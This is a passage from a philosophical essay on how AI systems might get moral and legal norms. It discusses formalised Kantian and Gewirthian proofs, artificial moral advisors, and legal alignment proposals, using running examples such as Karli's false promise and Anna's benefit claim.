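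Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, in *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, reply that pens and paper cannot reason either, yet nobody rejects a law because it was written with a pen. They regard AI as another way to write down human reasons. A statute records particular laws, they say, whereas an AI system records its makers' judgments about how laws ought to be made. Their example is SCOTUS.ai, a model they built to predict US Supreme Court decisions from the parties' briefs. They report 99% accuracy over two terms. To build it, they had to choose which features of a brief should count, and they chose analytic weight, authority, authenticity and emotional tone. They call each such choice legislative. On their view, the pages in the lazy congressman's bill do express human reasoning, namely that of the AI company's unelected staff.

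They are right that programmers make value judgments, as the programmers of the couple rule did. But predicting a decision is different from having a reason for it. If a judge always ruled for the more confident brief, a model that measured tone could predict every ruling, though none would have a good reason behind it. Gandall and colleagues concede that the Court perhaps ought not to consider such things. An engineer who sets the size of a neural network also does not thereby form a view about how to regulate broadband, which is one of Christiansen's other examples.

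The dispute matters less for moral norms than for enacted ones. Whether a text is positive law depends partly on who issued it, but a moral norm that is valid for every rational agent is valid whoever writes it down. One reader argued roughly this in a comment on Christiansen's essay, saying that if a society that had never heard of the Bible built an AI that produced the Ten Commandments, its members would make no grave mistake by following them. Christiansen's objection also does not rule out the rationalist's main proposal, in which philosophers derive the norms and a machine only applies them.

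### Kant's test as a logic

Kant's Formula of the Universal Law is a test that mentions no particular action or good. It permits people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle on which somebody acts, and it has the form "I will do this act for this purpose". The test is whether people can, without contradiction, will a world in which everyone acts on their maxim, not whether they would like that world.

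*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns Kant's test into a logic. Most earlier work in machine ethics encoded a list of moral rules, such as "do not harm". A program with only that rule would forbid surgery, so its makers would have to add an exception for surgeons, and more as other cases came up. Olson hopes that a program with Kant's test could judge such cases itself from ordinary facts.

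Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. Suppose Karli wants money to travel, and considers promising to repay her friend Jan with no intention of doing so. On a logical reading, universal false promising would destroy the practice of promising, so she could not conceive of her act in that world. This reading has trouble with murder, which doesn't depend on a social practice. On a teleological reading, the contradiction is a conflict with purposes that rational agents naturally have, such as happiness. Olson adopts the practical reading that Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, on which a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim.

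The main expressions of the logic are these:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a performs action b |
| Wills(a, φ) | Agent a aims to make φ true |
| Causes(Does(a, b), φ) | Agent a's performing b brings φ about |
| For(φ₁, φ₂) | The maxim of doing φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂ |
| Perm, Imp, Obl | The maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

A negated Does stands for an omission. Karli's maxim M is For(Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)). To turn it into a universal law, the program replaces the names with variables:

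∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

The law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Karli's maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when she wills both the maxim and this law, given the background facts.

Several rules describe rational willing. Someone who wills a thing does not will its opposite, and also wills whatever follows from it. Someone who acts on a maxim performs the act, and takes it to be a cause of the purpose. For Karli's case Olson adds three facts:

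- Somebody other than Karli also wills to have travel money.
- Promising to repay brings in travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. In that world nobody believes promises to repay.
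3. Promising to repay therefore brings in no money there, so Karli wills that her false promise to Jan *not* be a cause of her having it.
4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim, so she wills that her false promise *be* a cause of her having the money.
5. A rational agent cannot will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The third fact makes the proof much too easy. If a single false promise destroys everyone's trust, the one in Karli's own maxim is enough, and the contradiction follows even if she never wills the universal law. The program therefore reaches Kant's verdict without the part of his argument that is meant to justify it. The supposed fact is also untrue, since people break promises every day and others still lend them money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". The proof would then need the universal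 law again, because one liar would no longer be enough to end all trust.

Universalising does matter in Olson's proof about murder. Karli plans to kill Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone killed their rivals for a job, somebody who wanted this job would kill Karli, so she would not hold it securely. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because such surgery would still work if every surgeon did it. Both people may use a knife, but the verdicts differ because the logic evaluates the purpose along with the act.

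Another proof concerns the maxim "To have more leisure, I will never help anyone." Everybody needs help at some time, if only as an infant, so in a world where nobody helped, Karli would not be alive and could not will anything. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, and infer a duty to help some people sometimes, without a fixed rule about whom or when. In the formal version, an obligation attaches to an act together with its purpose, so the program derives a slightly odd result, that Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure.

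These verdicts depend on the background facts the program is given. Without the facts about trust, it would find no contradiction in Karli's false promise and would permit it. Kantians can accept this, since people also need to know how promises work before they can see what is wrong with false ones. Olson claims only that the background facts contain no moral judgments.

They also depend on how someone describes the act. Olson gives the example of a murderer whose maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells". The description is true, and the maxim might pass under it. An agent can also add detail. Suppose Karli's maxim is to make a false promise while wearing a green hat on the evening of her town's annual fair. Even if everyone adopted it, few people would lie, and lenders would still trust borrowers. Olson's program blocks the crudest version of this tailoring by replacing names with variables,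 so that Karli cannot make a law for herself alone. Olson also leaves the circumstances of an act out of maxims for now, because agents could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

The purpose needs a description too. If Karli kills Jan out of hatred and her only purpose is Jan's death, she could still achieve it in a world where everyone murders. Olson's rules would then produce a contradiction only if somebody also wished Karli dead. O'Neill and Barbara Herman argue that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgment, and Olson accepts that the logic reduces the need for such judgment but may not remove it. This is a serious limit, because a machine that needs moral judgment to describe the case has not derived its verdict from reason and plain facts alone.

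### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from something that even an amoral person must accept, namely that he or she acts. The argument is in the first person:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose E.
2. E is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
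5. So I have a claim right to them, meaning that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every agent can reason in this way, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect others' freedom and well-being as well as its own. András Kornai has proposed it as a way to keep a very capable AI safe. An AI that recognised itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

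Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. They combined a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which handles duties that arise when somebody has broken another duty, with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is. This definition of validity suits an argument that each agent is supposed to work through for themselves. A standard laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

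The argument did not go through as Gewirth had left it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or change these premises:

| Premise | Change | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent is an agent from every perspective | Added | To make agency an essential property |
| If something possible is good for me a priori, I ought to pursue it | Added | To get from "good" to "ought" |
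| Anyone might have freedom and well-being, and might lack them | Added | This logic allows no duty to do the impossible or the unavoidable |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Amends Kant's "ought implies can" | To get from a duty to a duty that its object be possible |
| Something is impossible in the actual circumstances exactly when somebody interferes with it | Added | To get from that duty to a duty not to interfere |

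In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) describe the issues they fixed as minor and note that their amendment to Kant's principle is close to Gewirth's own wording. They used Gewirth's theory to demonstrate a method, not to defend it.

Some of the additions are substantial. The premise about interference, for example, holds in both directions, so it implies that if a flood makes it impossible for Karli to be well, somebody has interfered with her well-being. The proof relies on this equivalence to replace "it is possible for me to have freedom and well-being" with "nobody interferes with them" inside an obligation.

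The premise about goodness causes a worse problem because of how Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded it. They wrote it as a conditional obligation, which says that any possible state of affairs φ ought to be so *given that* φ is good for the agent a priori. The problem arises in four steps.

1. In Carmo and Jones's logic, an obligation to φ given σ exists only if φ and σ can be true together.
2. Here σ is the statement that φ is good for the agent from every perspective. Its truth does not vary from one possible situation to another, so if it can be true, it is true.
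3. The premise asserts an obligation of this kind for every possible φ.
4. So every possible state of affairs is good a priori for every agent.

Under another of the added premises, it is possible to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is good for every agent too. The remaining steps then work as before and yield a claim right to *lack* freedom and well-being. The published proof relies on the same feature of the logic to show that freedom and well-being are good, which makes Gewirth's starting point, that the agent acts, superfluous.

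Isabelle would not have flagged this problem, because the premises are consistent in a logic that tolerates conflicting obligations. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirmed this consistency with a companion program, Nitpick. Gewirth is not to blame, since an ordinary conditional would repair the premise: if φ is good for me a priori, and φ might or might not come about, then φ ought to be so. The right to freedom and well-being still follows, now from the fact that somebody acts, but the right to lack them does not.

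*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which sets out a general framework for such encodings, cites the Gewirth proof as evidence for the approach. The proof is good evidence that the logic can express a complicated ethical theory, but weaker evidence that an encoding which passes every check means what its authors intended.

The last step of the argument, from "I" to everyone, also needs care. The theorem in the 2018 version is that each agent has the right from that agent's own perspective. A critic of Gewirth could accept this, because Karli and Jan can each believe that they themselves have a right without being committed to respecting the other's. In April 2019 Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a proof of a stronger theorem, that every agent has the right from every perspective.

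### The premise that contains the "ought"

Facts about Anna's flat cannot by themselves establish what the officials ought to do, and David Hume raised the same difficulty for writers on morals in the eighteenth century. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adopts Daniel Singer's modern version of Hume's point, which covers only "relevantly normative" conclusions and so excludes trivial cases. For example, "grass is green" entails "grass is green or Clark ought to resign", but this gives Clark no reason to resign.

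Kim and colleagues direct the point mainly at machines that learn values from human behaviour. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist language from people on Twitter, but their using it did not make it right. Training on the opinions of professional ethicists would not solve the problem, since studies have found that their judgments are open to bias too. Kim and colleagues therefore want machines to get their principles from ethical theory and use observation only to establish facts. This supports the rationalist against anyone who would simply copy human behaviour, but it also means the principles need their own justification.

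Formalisation makes it easy to find the premise that introduces the "ought". For Aquinas it is the first precept, that good is to be done, and Viola accepts that without it natural law would struggle to answer the charge that it derives values from facts. For Gewirth it is the added premise that leads from "good" to "ought". In the Kantian logic it is the rule that a maxim is impermissible when willing it universally produces a contradiction. Olson's description of that logic as reasoning from non-normative principles to moral norms leaves this rule out. Without it, the program could still prove that Karli's will is inconsistent, but not that she would be doing anything wrong.

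Rationalists reply that relying on a normative premise is not a problem if nobody can coherently reject it. Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary", meaning that agents must accept each step simply because they act. Anyone who denies acting for purposes presumably has some purpose in denying it. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending Gewirth, claims that the conclusion is as certain as the principle of noncontradiction. Finnis argues similarly that a sceptic who argues that knowledge is not worth having apparently thinks that this claim is worth knowing.

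The reply works well for the first step of Gewirth's argument but less well for the fifth. Karli can admit that she acts, that she needs freedom and well-being, and that she wants Jan to leave her alone. She can lock her door and prepare to defend herself. None of this obliges her to claim that Jan *ought* to leave her alone, and without making that claim she can refuse to recognise Jan's claim without contradicting herself. Gewirth answers that anyone who regards something as indispensable must also hold that others ought not to take it away. On his view, Karli makes this claim simply as an agent, so she has to grant it to every other agent.

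Isabelle cannot settle this dispute, because the encoding already assumes one side's answer. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's logic, the expression for "good" always specifies the agent for whom something is good, but the expression for "ought" does not specify an agent, so an obligation that rests on Karli's interests is also one that Jan has to respect. Someone who doubts Gewirth's fifth step will reject this feature of the encoding, and will find that the proof, though correct, does not answer their objection.

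The argument from self-defeat also falls short of showing that the Principle of Generic Consistency is true. If no agent could deny the principle without contradiction, it would follow only that every consistent agent accepts it. A Kantian such as Korsgaard would think little more is needed, because on her view a norm has authority over agents when being an agent commits them to it. Such a norm would not depend on what any particular agent believed or preferred, though it would depend on there being agents. Kornai's proposal also requires the machine to have consistency as a goal, because otherwise the threat of contradiction would not restrain it.

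Moral realists such as Kramer want more than this, because they hold that basic moral principles do not depend on anybody's mind. If they are right, a code's content could be fully objective, but they have no reason to expect formalisation to reveal which code meets that standard. One team could encode "everyone has a right to freedom" and another "only the strong have a right to freedom", and a proof checker would accept valid derivations from both.

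Anti-realists deny that such principles exist. J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral claims aim to describe objective requirements, and that there are none. On his view, the axioms of a rationalist's moral code would be false, however rigorous the proofs. Expressivists, who think moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, can still value a formal code for making a set of attitudes consistent and open to inspection, without supposing that its content is objective.

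Realists and anti-realists can therefore agree about what the software does, and both could accept what Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020) propose in *Reasonable Machines*. They would attach a separate reasoning system to an AI whose own workings are opaque. Before the AI acted, this system would look for a justification in moral and legal theories that regulators had defined, and it could draw on several ethical traditions at once. The public could then read and criticise the justification. Although Benzmüller helped to build the Gewirth proof, the paper does not propose giving machines a single derived morality. The theories would be in the machine because regulators chose them, so anyone who objects to a theory can ask what entitled the regulators to choose it.

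## The case for seeking impartiality or legitimacy instead

Designers can decide which norms a machine should use without first settling which moral theory is true. One way is to let each user supply their own values and have the machine apply them without the bias and inattention that distort human judgment. Another is to take the norms from institutions whose authority people already have grounds to accept, above all elected legislatures and the courts. Supporters of either approach can admit that the norms may be wrong, because they expect the first to provide impartiality and the second legitimacy.

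### The ideal observer

Adam Smith's idea of judging two competing interests with the eyes of a third person became the basis of a theory of morality called ideal observer theory. According to the philosopher Kawall, commentators have read both Smith and David Hume as ideal observer theorists, and Roderick Firth gave the theory perhaps its best-known explicit defence in 1952. Firth held that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. On this theory, a whole society can be mistaken in approving of slavery, because its members lack some of the facts or profit from the practice.

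Firth's observer has six traits. It is

- omniscient about all facts other than ethical ones;
- "omnipercipient", meaning that it can imagine and use all those facts at once;
- disinterested, so that it favours no person or thing merely for being that particular one;
- dispassionate;
- consistent;
- in all other respects a normal human being.

Firth could not limit the observer's knowledge to morally relevant facts, because saying which facts are relevant would have required the account of morality that the observer was supposed to provide.

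Jonathan Harrison objected in 1956 that no ideal observer exists. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, accept that no human could be one but think that software could come closer. They argue that people often fail to meet their own moral standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of, or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. Committed egalitarians can have racist intuitions that distort their judgments. An artificial moral advisor would gather the facts, compare the options and recommend whichever best meets the moral criteria its user has entered.

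The advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, as Firth required, and disinterested unless its user told it to favour someone. It would not be omniscient, because a working program has to select facts, and it would use the user's values to select them. It would not be a normal human being either, though Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the user and the advisor together would make up for that.

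When an advisor takes its values from the user, every recommendation it makes implicitly means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Firth, by contrast, called his observer "absolute" because its ethical statements did not refer to anyone's own likes or beliefs.

### Two users and two restaurants

In 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a version of the advisor in which users rank or weight a list of values. Suppose that Maya and Tom each use such a program to choose a restaurant. Maya cares mostly about animals, and Tom mostly about how employers treat their staff. Aldo's serves no meat but pays its waiters badly, while Brook's pays well but buys meat from intensive farms. The program rates each restaurant out of ten for animal welfare and for pay. Each user chooses a weight *w* for animals, which leaves 1 − *w* for pay.

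| | Animals | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldo's | 9 | 3 | 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w* |
| Brook's | 2 | 8 | 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 6*w* |

Maya sets *w* at 0.7, so Aldo's scores 7.2 and Brook's scores 3.8. Tom sets it at 0.2, so Aldo's scores 4.2 and Brook's scores 6.8. The advisor therefore recommends Aldo's to Maya and Brook's to Tom.

The two recommendations do not contradict each other, because each is conditional on the weight the user entered. Maya would have received Tom's answer if she had entered his weight. She will be sent to Aldo's again if she asks next month and neither her weight nor the restaurants have changed. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign influenced people's choices, and neither Maya nor Tom would defend choosing on that basis. But the advisor cannot determine whose values are better.

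The advisor's disinterest also does not guarantee that anyone will act well. A selfish user could set it to put the user's comfort first, and it would do so without being swayed by anything else. It would then be impartial only in the broadest, formal sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) distinguishes from moral impartiality.

Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have a panel of moral experts build in basic filters, for example to stop the advisor from recommending killing or theft. They argue that this does not require refuting moral relativism. Liberal societies already enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life, whatever individual citizens believe, because people have to live together.

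### Whether users have values to enter

The filters bring back the question of who chooses the norms. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that the experts would have to rank some principles above others when nobody agrees on the order. The filters could also conflict with reasonable requests. A rule against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and a rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker.

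Giubilini and Savulescu expected such objections. They reply that cases where killing or stealing is right are very rare, that users would know the advisor cannot help with them, and that better software might one day recognise the exceptions. This is a fair answer about killing, but it is less convincing about the minority-owned business, since people decide where to shop every week.

A single user's values also conflict with one another, and Liu and colleagues say this happens daily. The restaurant program handles such conflicts with arithmetic. Its recommendation switches when *w* passes 5/12, or about 0.42, so if Maya's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.40, the program would send her to Brook's instead. Few people know their own values that precisely. Somebody also had to score the wages at Aldo's as a 3, a value judgment that neither Maya nor Tom made.

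Values change too. Liu and colleagues give the example of watching the video of George Floyd's murder, which might alter how much someone cares about racial justice within minutes. An advisor set up the week before would keep applying the old priorities. But Giubilini and Savulescu do allow for users revising their values. They describe someone who asks for utilitarian advice and is told to give most of their income to charity. The user might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and adopt another view. Either way, the surprising advice has helped the user towards reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together.

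This reply does not answer a deeper objection from Liu and colleagues. Psychological experiments show that moral judgments vary with a case's framing, for instance whether harm comes from an action or an omission. Giubilini and Savulescu treat such variation as a fault to correct. Liu and colleagues think that people partly construct their values in response to each situation, and that this flexibility is useful. If so, there is no bias-free moment when Maya could enter her true weights. The advisor would be consistently applying the values she had at one moment, and it isn't clear why those should override what she thinks when she is standing outside Brook's.

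They also doubt that users would reflect on unwelcome advice. In studies they cite, people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgment when it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. An advisor that learned from which recommendations its user accepted might end up repeating the user's opinions, so even an impartial program can leave its user as biased as before.

Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrower advisor for doctors. Clinical ethics already has a widely taught set of principles (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice), and trained ethicists could help design the system. Balancing the principles would still be difficult. Giubilini and Savulescu had pointed to IBM's Watson as a model of computerised medical advice, but Watson recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and its only goal was disease-free survival, which left out what individual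 patients valued.

### Correcting the judgments people already make

One medical project stays closer to Firth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which patient should get a dead donor's kidney. They want an AI system to predict what the surgeon would decide if informed, rational and unbiased.

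Their team begins by asking members of the public which features of patients should matter, and plans to survey doctors and administrators as well. In preliminary results, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. The researchers then ask participants to choose between two patients whose relevant features conflict, or to toss a coin, and use machine learning to model each person's choices.

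The next step is to correct the model. Withholding a patient's race from participants prevents it from influencing them directly, but postcodes can reveal it, so the researchers would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney. They would estimate the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information and seeing whether their choices change. They would detect confusion by varying how many features participants have to consider at once. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from a reasonable response to context, the same difficulty that Liu and colleagues raise about framing.

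This method gives the surgeon a reason to stop and think if the model's answer differs from a decision made while sleepy. Unlike some ideal observer theorists, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the observer's judgment as fallible evidence about morality. They do not claim that the method reveals what is really right. They also suggest combining the individual models into group models, and call the general method "artificial improved democracy". They do not know which of several competing ways to combine the models is best.

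### Law as information

Another problem with having a machine apply survey results to everyone is that nobody elected the participants, and people who disagree with them have no reason to accept their answers as binding. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) argues that law is a better source because it combines people's preferences through a process that carries authority, and because a court can settle what the law requires. The paper covers what AI systems can learn from law, not how governments can enforce law against them.

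The approach starts from the problem that AI developers train a system by rewarding some actions in some situations, but cannot specify the value of every action in every situation it may later meet. Legislators and parties to a contract cannot foresee everything either, and lawyers have spent centuries developing ways to deal with this, such as broad standards and methods of interpretation. Nay would use these methods to help an AI system work out what its user wants, and public law to determine what the system should not do to everyone else. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, shows how legislators weigh convenience against the risk of a crash.

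In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, a later version of the argument, Nay gives six reasons for preferring law to ethical theory as the main target. Ethics has no single theory precise enough to build from, no agreed way of testing its theories outside universities, and no settled precedents. Even if developers agreed on a theory, they would have no way to get the public to accept it and no public process for revising it as moral opinion changed, whereas legislatures have both. The sixth reason is that companies fear liability, so they will want AI systems that keep to the law.

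Johnston treats democratic law and consensus ethics as essentially equivalent, but Nay concedes that law reflects who has held political power and is an imperfect record of what citizens value. Ethics would still have to guide AI systems where the law has gaps or is prejudiced. Nay nevertheless thinks legislation is better evidence of citizens' values than polls, whose results depend heavily on wording, because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their jobs.

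This argument combines two reasons for following law, and they can conflict. If statutes matter as evidence of what people value, a machine should discount an old statute that most people now reject. But if they matter because an accountable legislature enacted them, that statute still binds until the legislature repeals it. Nay suggests research on giving some laws more weight than others, partly to allow for historical injustice. This makes sense if law is evidence of what people value, but whoever set the weights would be deciding how much each law counts without any legislature's authorisation.

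### Legal alignment and its three pathways

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) base more of their argument on authority. People may never agree on whether an action is moral, but a formal process can often determine whether it is lawful. In a democracy, citizens can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with the constitutions that AI companies write for their own models, usually with little public involvement.

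Someone concerned with legitimacy would instead object mainly that nobody authorised the six-month definition the program used in Anna's case, whether or not it is sensible. A campaigner who thinks the couple rule unjust can try to persuade voters and their representatives, but Anna cannot vote out the programmers who supplied the definition.

Kolt and colleagues divide research on legal alignment into three pathways. One uses the content of law as a target, so that an AI system follows the rules that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally apply to AI. For instance, a system building a website would respect copyright and check the licences of any pictures it used.

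Another pathway borrows methods of legal interpretation. Suppose a user asks a system to find out who runs several anonymous social media accounts, and the system's instructions say only to "respect privacy". The system could compare the request with earlier cases and identify the instruction's purpose, as a judge does with a vague statute. The instruction may be a company's own rule, with only the method of interpreting it taken from law.

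The remaining pathway is to borrow legal structures. A personal assistant that makes payments could follow the principles of agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It would stay within the authority its user had given it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when it was unsure.

Only the first of these pathways takes its norms from a legislature or court. The case for the other two is mainly that lawyers have found methods that work. Contract lawyers in a dictatorship may have found the same methods, so the fact that they work doesn't make them legitimate.

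Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a lower bound. Law leaves much of private life unregulated, so a system could be cruel or useless without breaking it, and developers need other standards too. They also warn that strict compliance can be harmful. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would not speed even to get a dying passenger to hospital. Legal systems have ways of forgiving some violations, and acts of civil disobedience have sometimes been right. If a good system should sometimes break the law, compliance may be a sound default, but it is not a minimum that good conduct always meets, so "lower bound" is a slightly misleading name.

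### The choices that remain

A developer who decides that a system should follow the law still has to decide which law. Kolt and colleagues list the many options in a table. Suppose a company in California runs a model on servers in Ireland, and a user in Berlin asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous account. The owner lives in Toronto. The system could follow the law of any of these places. Courts have principles for resolving such conflicts, but Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction governs an AI system's conduct.

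Someone also has to choose which areas of law to use. The options include contract and property law, criminal law, constitutional law and international law, and these can lead to different conclusions. Constitutional rights, for example, mostly protect people against the state, so a developer who makes a private company's chatbot respect them is extending them beyond their usual scope.

The choice of interpretive method can decide a case. In Anna's case, a textualist might side with Davies, going by the ordinary meaning of "couple". A purposivist, who reads a statute in light of its aim, might side with Clark, reasoning that the legislature wanted to account for the money people save by sharing a home. Kolt and colleagues avoid choosing between theories of law because they want lawyers of every school to be able to support the project. That is reasonable in a survey of a new field, but a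 working system has to use some method to read Anna's statute. If a developer picks that method, the legislature's authority does not cover the choice.

### Wicked statutes

The hardest test for legitimacy is a law that was properly enacted but is plainly unjust. Lawyers have argued about such laws with particular urgency since the fall of the Nazi regime. In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a former Weimar minister of justice, proposed that judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to be able to rely on the law, but should not apply one whose injustice is intolerable. He thought a statute was never law at all if its makers did not even aim at justice and deliberately denied people equality.

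The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1958 with the case of a German woman who, wanting to get rid of her husband, reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler, which was a crime under Nazi statutes. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. When prosecutors charged her after the war with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, she answered that the statutes had made her conduct lawful. Hart thought it more honest to admit that the statutes had been law, and to pass a retrospective law if punishing her mattered enough. He argued that a statute could be valid and still be too evil to obey. Hart had relied on a misleading report of the judgment and later agreed to treat the case as hypothetical, but this does not affect his argument.

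Suppose that in 1944 an AI system had been reading private letters for the German police, with instructions to follow the law. If Radbruch was right, it could refuse to report insults to Hitler and still be following its instructions, provided it could recognise intolerable injustice. If Hart was right, it would need a separate instruction to disobey some valid laws. Either way, its designers would have to give it a moral standard that it could not infer from the statute's enactment. Hart and Radbruch agreed that a decent person needs such a standard, but disagreed about whether it belongs in the definition of law.

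Kolt and colleagues leave the dispute open. They say that a robustly aligned system must clearly refuse to comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about more ordinary injustice, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it by voting. The couple rule could be a law of this kind if few voters claim the supplement. They also warn that a system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law. One response they suggest is to have AI systems follow the human rights recognised in international law where domestic law violates them.

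This would give the system a public standard that its developer did not invent. But human rights treaties are written in general terms, and undemocratic governments helped to draft and adopt many of them. If such treaties should override a statute that an elected parliament has passed, that must be at least partly because their content protects something that matters regardless of what a majority decides, and not simply because they were made more democratically.

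Law made without any democratic process is a problem for the argument. Nay says in a footnote that the approach is "premised on law from democracy", and adds that democracy is increasingly common, but that doesn't help someone who lives under a dictatorship. Kolt and colleagues likewise attribute legitimacy to law "at least in democratic societies". A developer who sells the same system in a democracy and a dictatorship therefore needs another reason to follow the dictatorship's laws, such as the value of public order, or a standard for deciding when not to follow them.

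AI could weaken the argument in democracies too. If legislators enact text written by AI systems, as in Christiansen's story of the lazy congressman, and AI systems then follow that text, those systems are in effect writing their own rules. Nay would reserve lawmaking for humans. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI's role in it and keeping consequential decisions with people.

### Which kinds of objectivity survive

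Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their advisor is impartial, in the sense that it never departs from its user's criteria for anyone's sake. They also claim that it is uniform for a single user, who will get the same advice whenever the criteria and the facts are the same. They give up uniformity between users, who can get different advice, as Maya and Tom did. Apart from a few filters, they also give up objectivity of content, which Firth's observer was meant to secure. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg keep a weaker link to objectivity of content, since they think an idealised judgment is evidence of what is right.

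Nay and Kolt and colleagues also give up the claim that the norms are morally right. They keep the more modest objectivity of positive law, whose validity does not depend on what a developer or user would prefer. They also want impartiality, since the law is supposed to apply equally to everyone, and some uniformity within each jurisdiction, though two systems that use different methods to interpret statutes could still disagree about Anna. Legitimacy gives Anna a reason to accept a decision she believes is mistaken, and a way to challenge the rule behind it, although it is not one of the three meanings of objectivity.

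## The case that norms cannot be fully stated in advance

Formalists, moral rationalists and supporters of legal alignment disagree about where a machine's norms should come from, but most of them expect somebody to state the norms before cases arise. Sceptics think nobody can do this completely. They argue that even the best general rule will go wrong somewhere, because it has to cover in a few words situations that differ in countless ways.

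A machine could apply an incomplete code impartially and uniformly. The sceptics dispute its objectivity of content, because it would sometimes give a wrong answer even though its proof was valid.

### Equity

The argument goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asks how an equitable decision can be better than a just one if justice is itself good. He answers that equity is a kind of justice that corrects what is just according to the law.

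The law needs correcting because legislators have to use general terms, even about matters on which no general statement is correct. They therefore lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that there are exceptions. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the legislator, because the difficulty comes from the nature of human action. When an exception turns up, the judge should decide as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone. Aquinas took a similar view, and thought that precepts fail more often as they become more detailed.

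A coder will want to add the exception to the code. Suppose a tribunal decides that Anna and Ben are not a couple, and the drafters add "unless they have separated and cannot afford to live apart". The next claimant has also separated and can afford a room, but only one two hours from her job. The new exception is also a general rule, so Aristotle's argument applies to it too. Revision may still be worthwhile, since each round might leave fewer mistakes, but the drafters cannot tell when they have finished.

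### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) traces the problem to language. He imagines a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. General words need a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate at all. Hart calls the unclear cases around this core a penumbra. They resemble the standard case in some respects and differ from it in others.

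Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra. From "no vehicle may enter" and "roller skates are vehicles", a program can infer that roller skates may not enter, but somebody has to decide that roller skates are vehicles. Hart accepts that this decision can be rational, but it has to be justified by something other than logic, often a view about what the rule ought to be.

Hart later called this feature of words open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann pointed out that even what counts as "gold" could become doubtful if chemists found a metal that passed every known test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. A sharper definition removes the doubts people already have but cannot remove those nobody has thought of yet.

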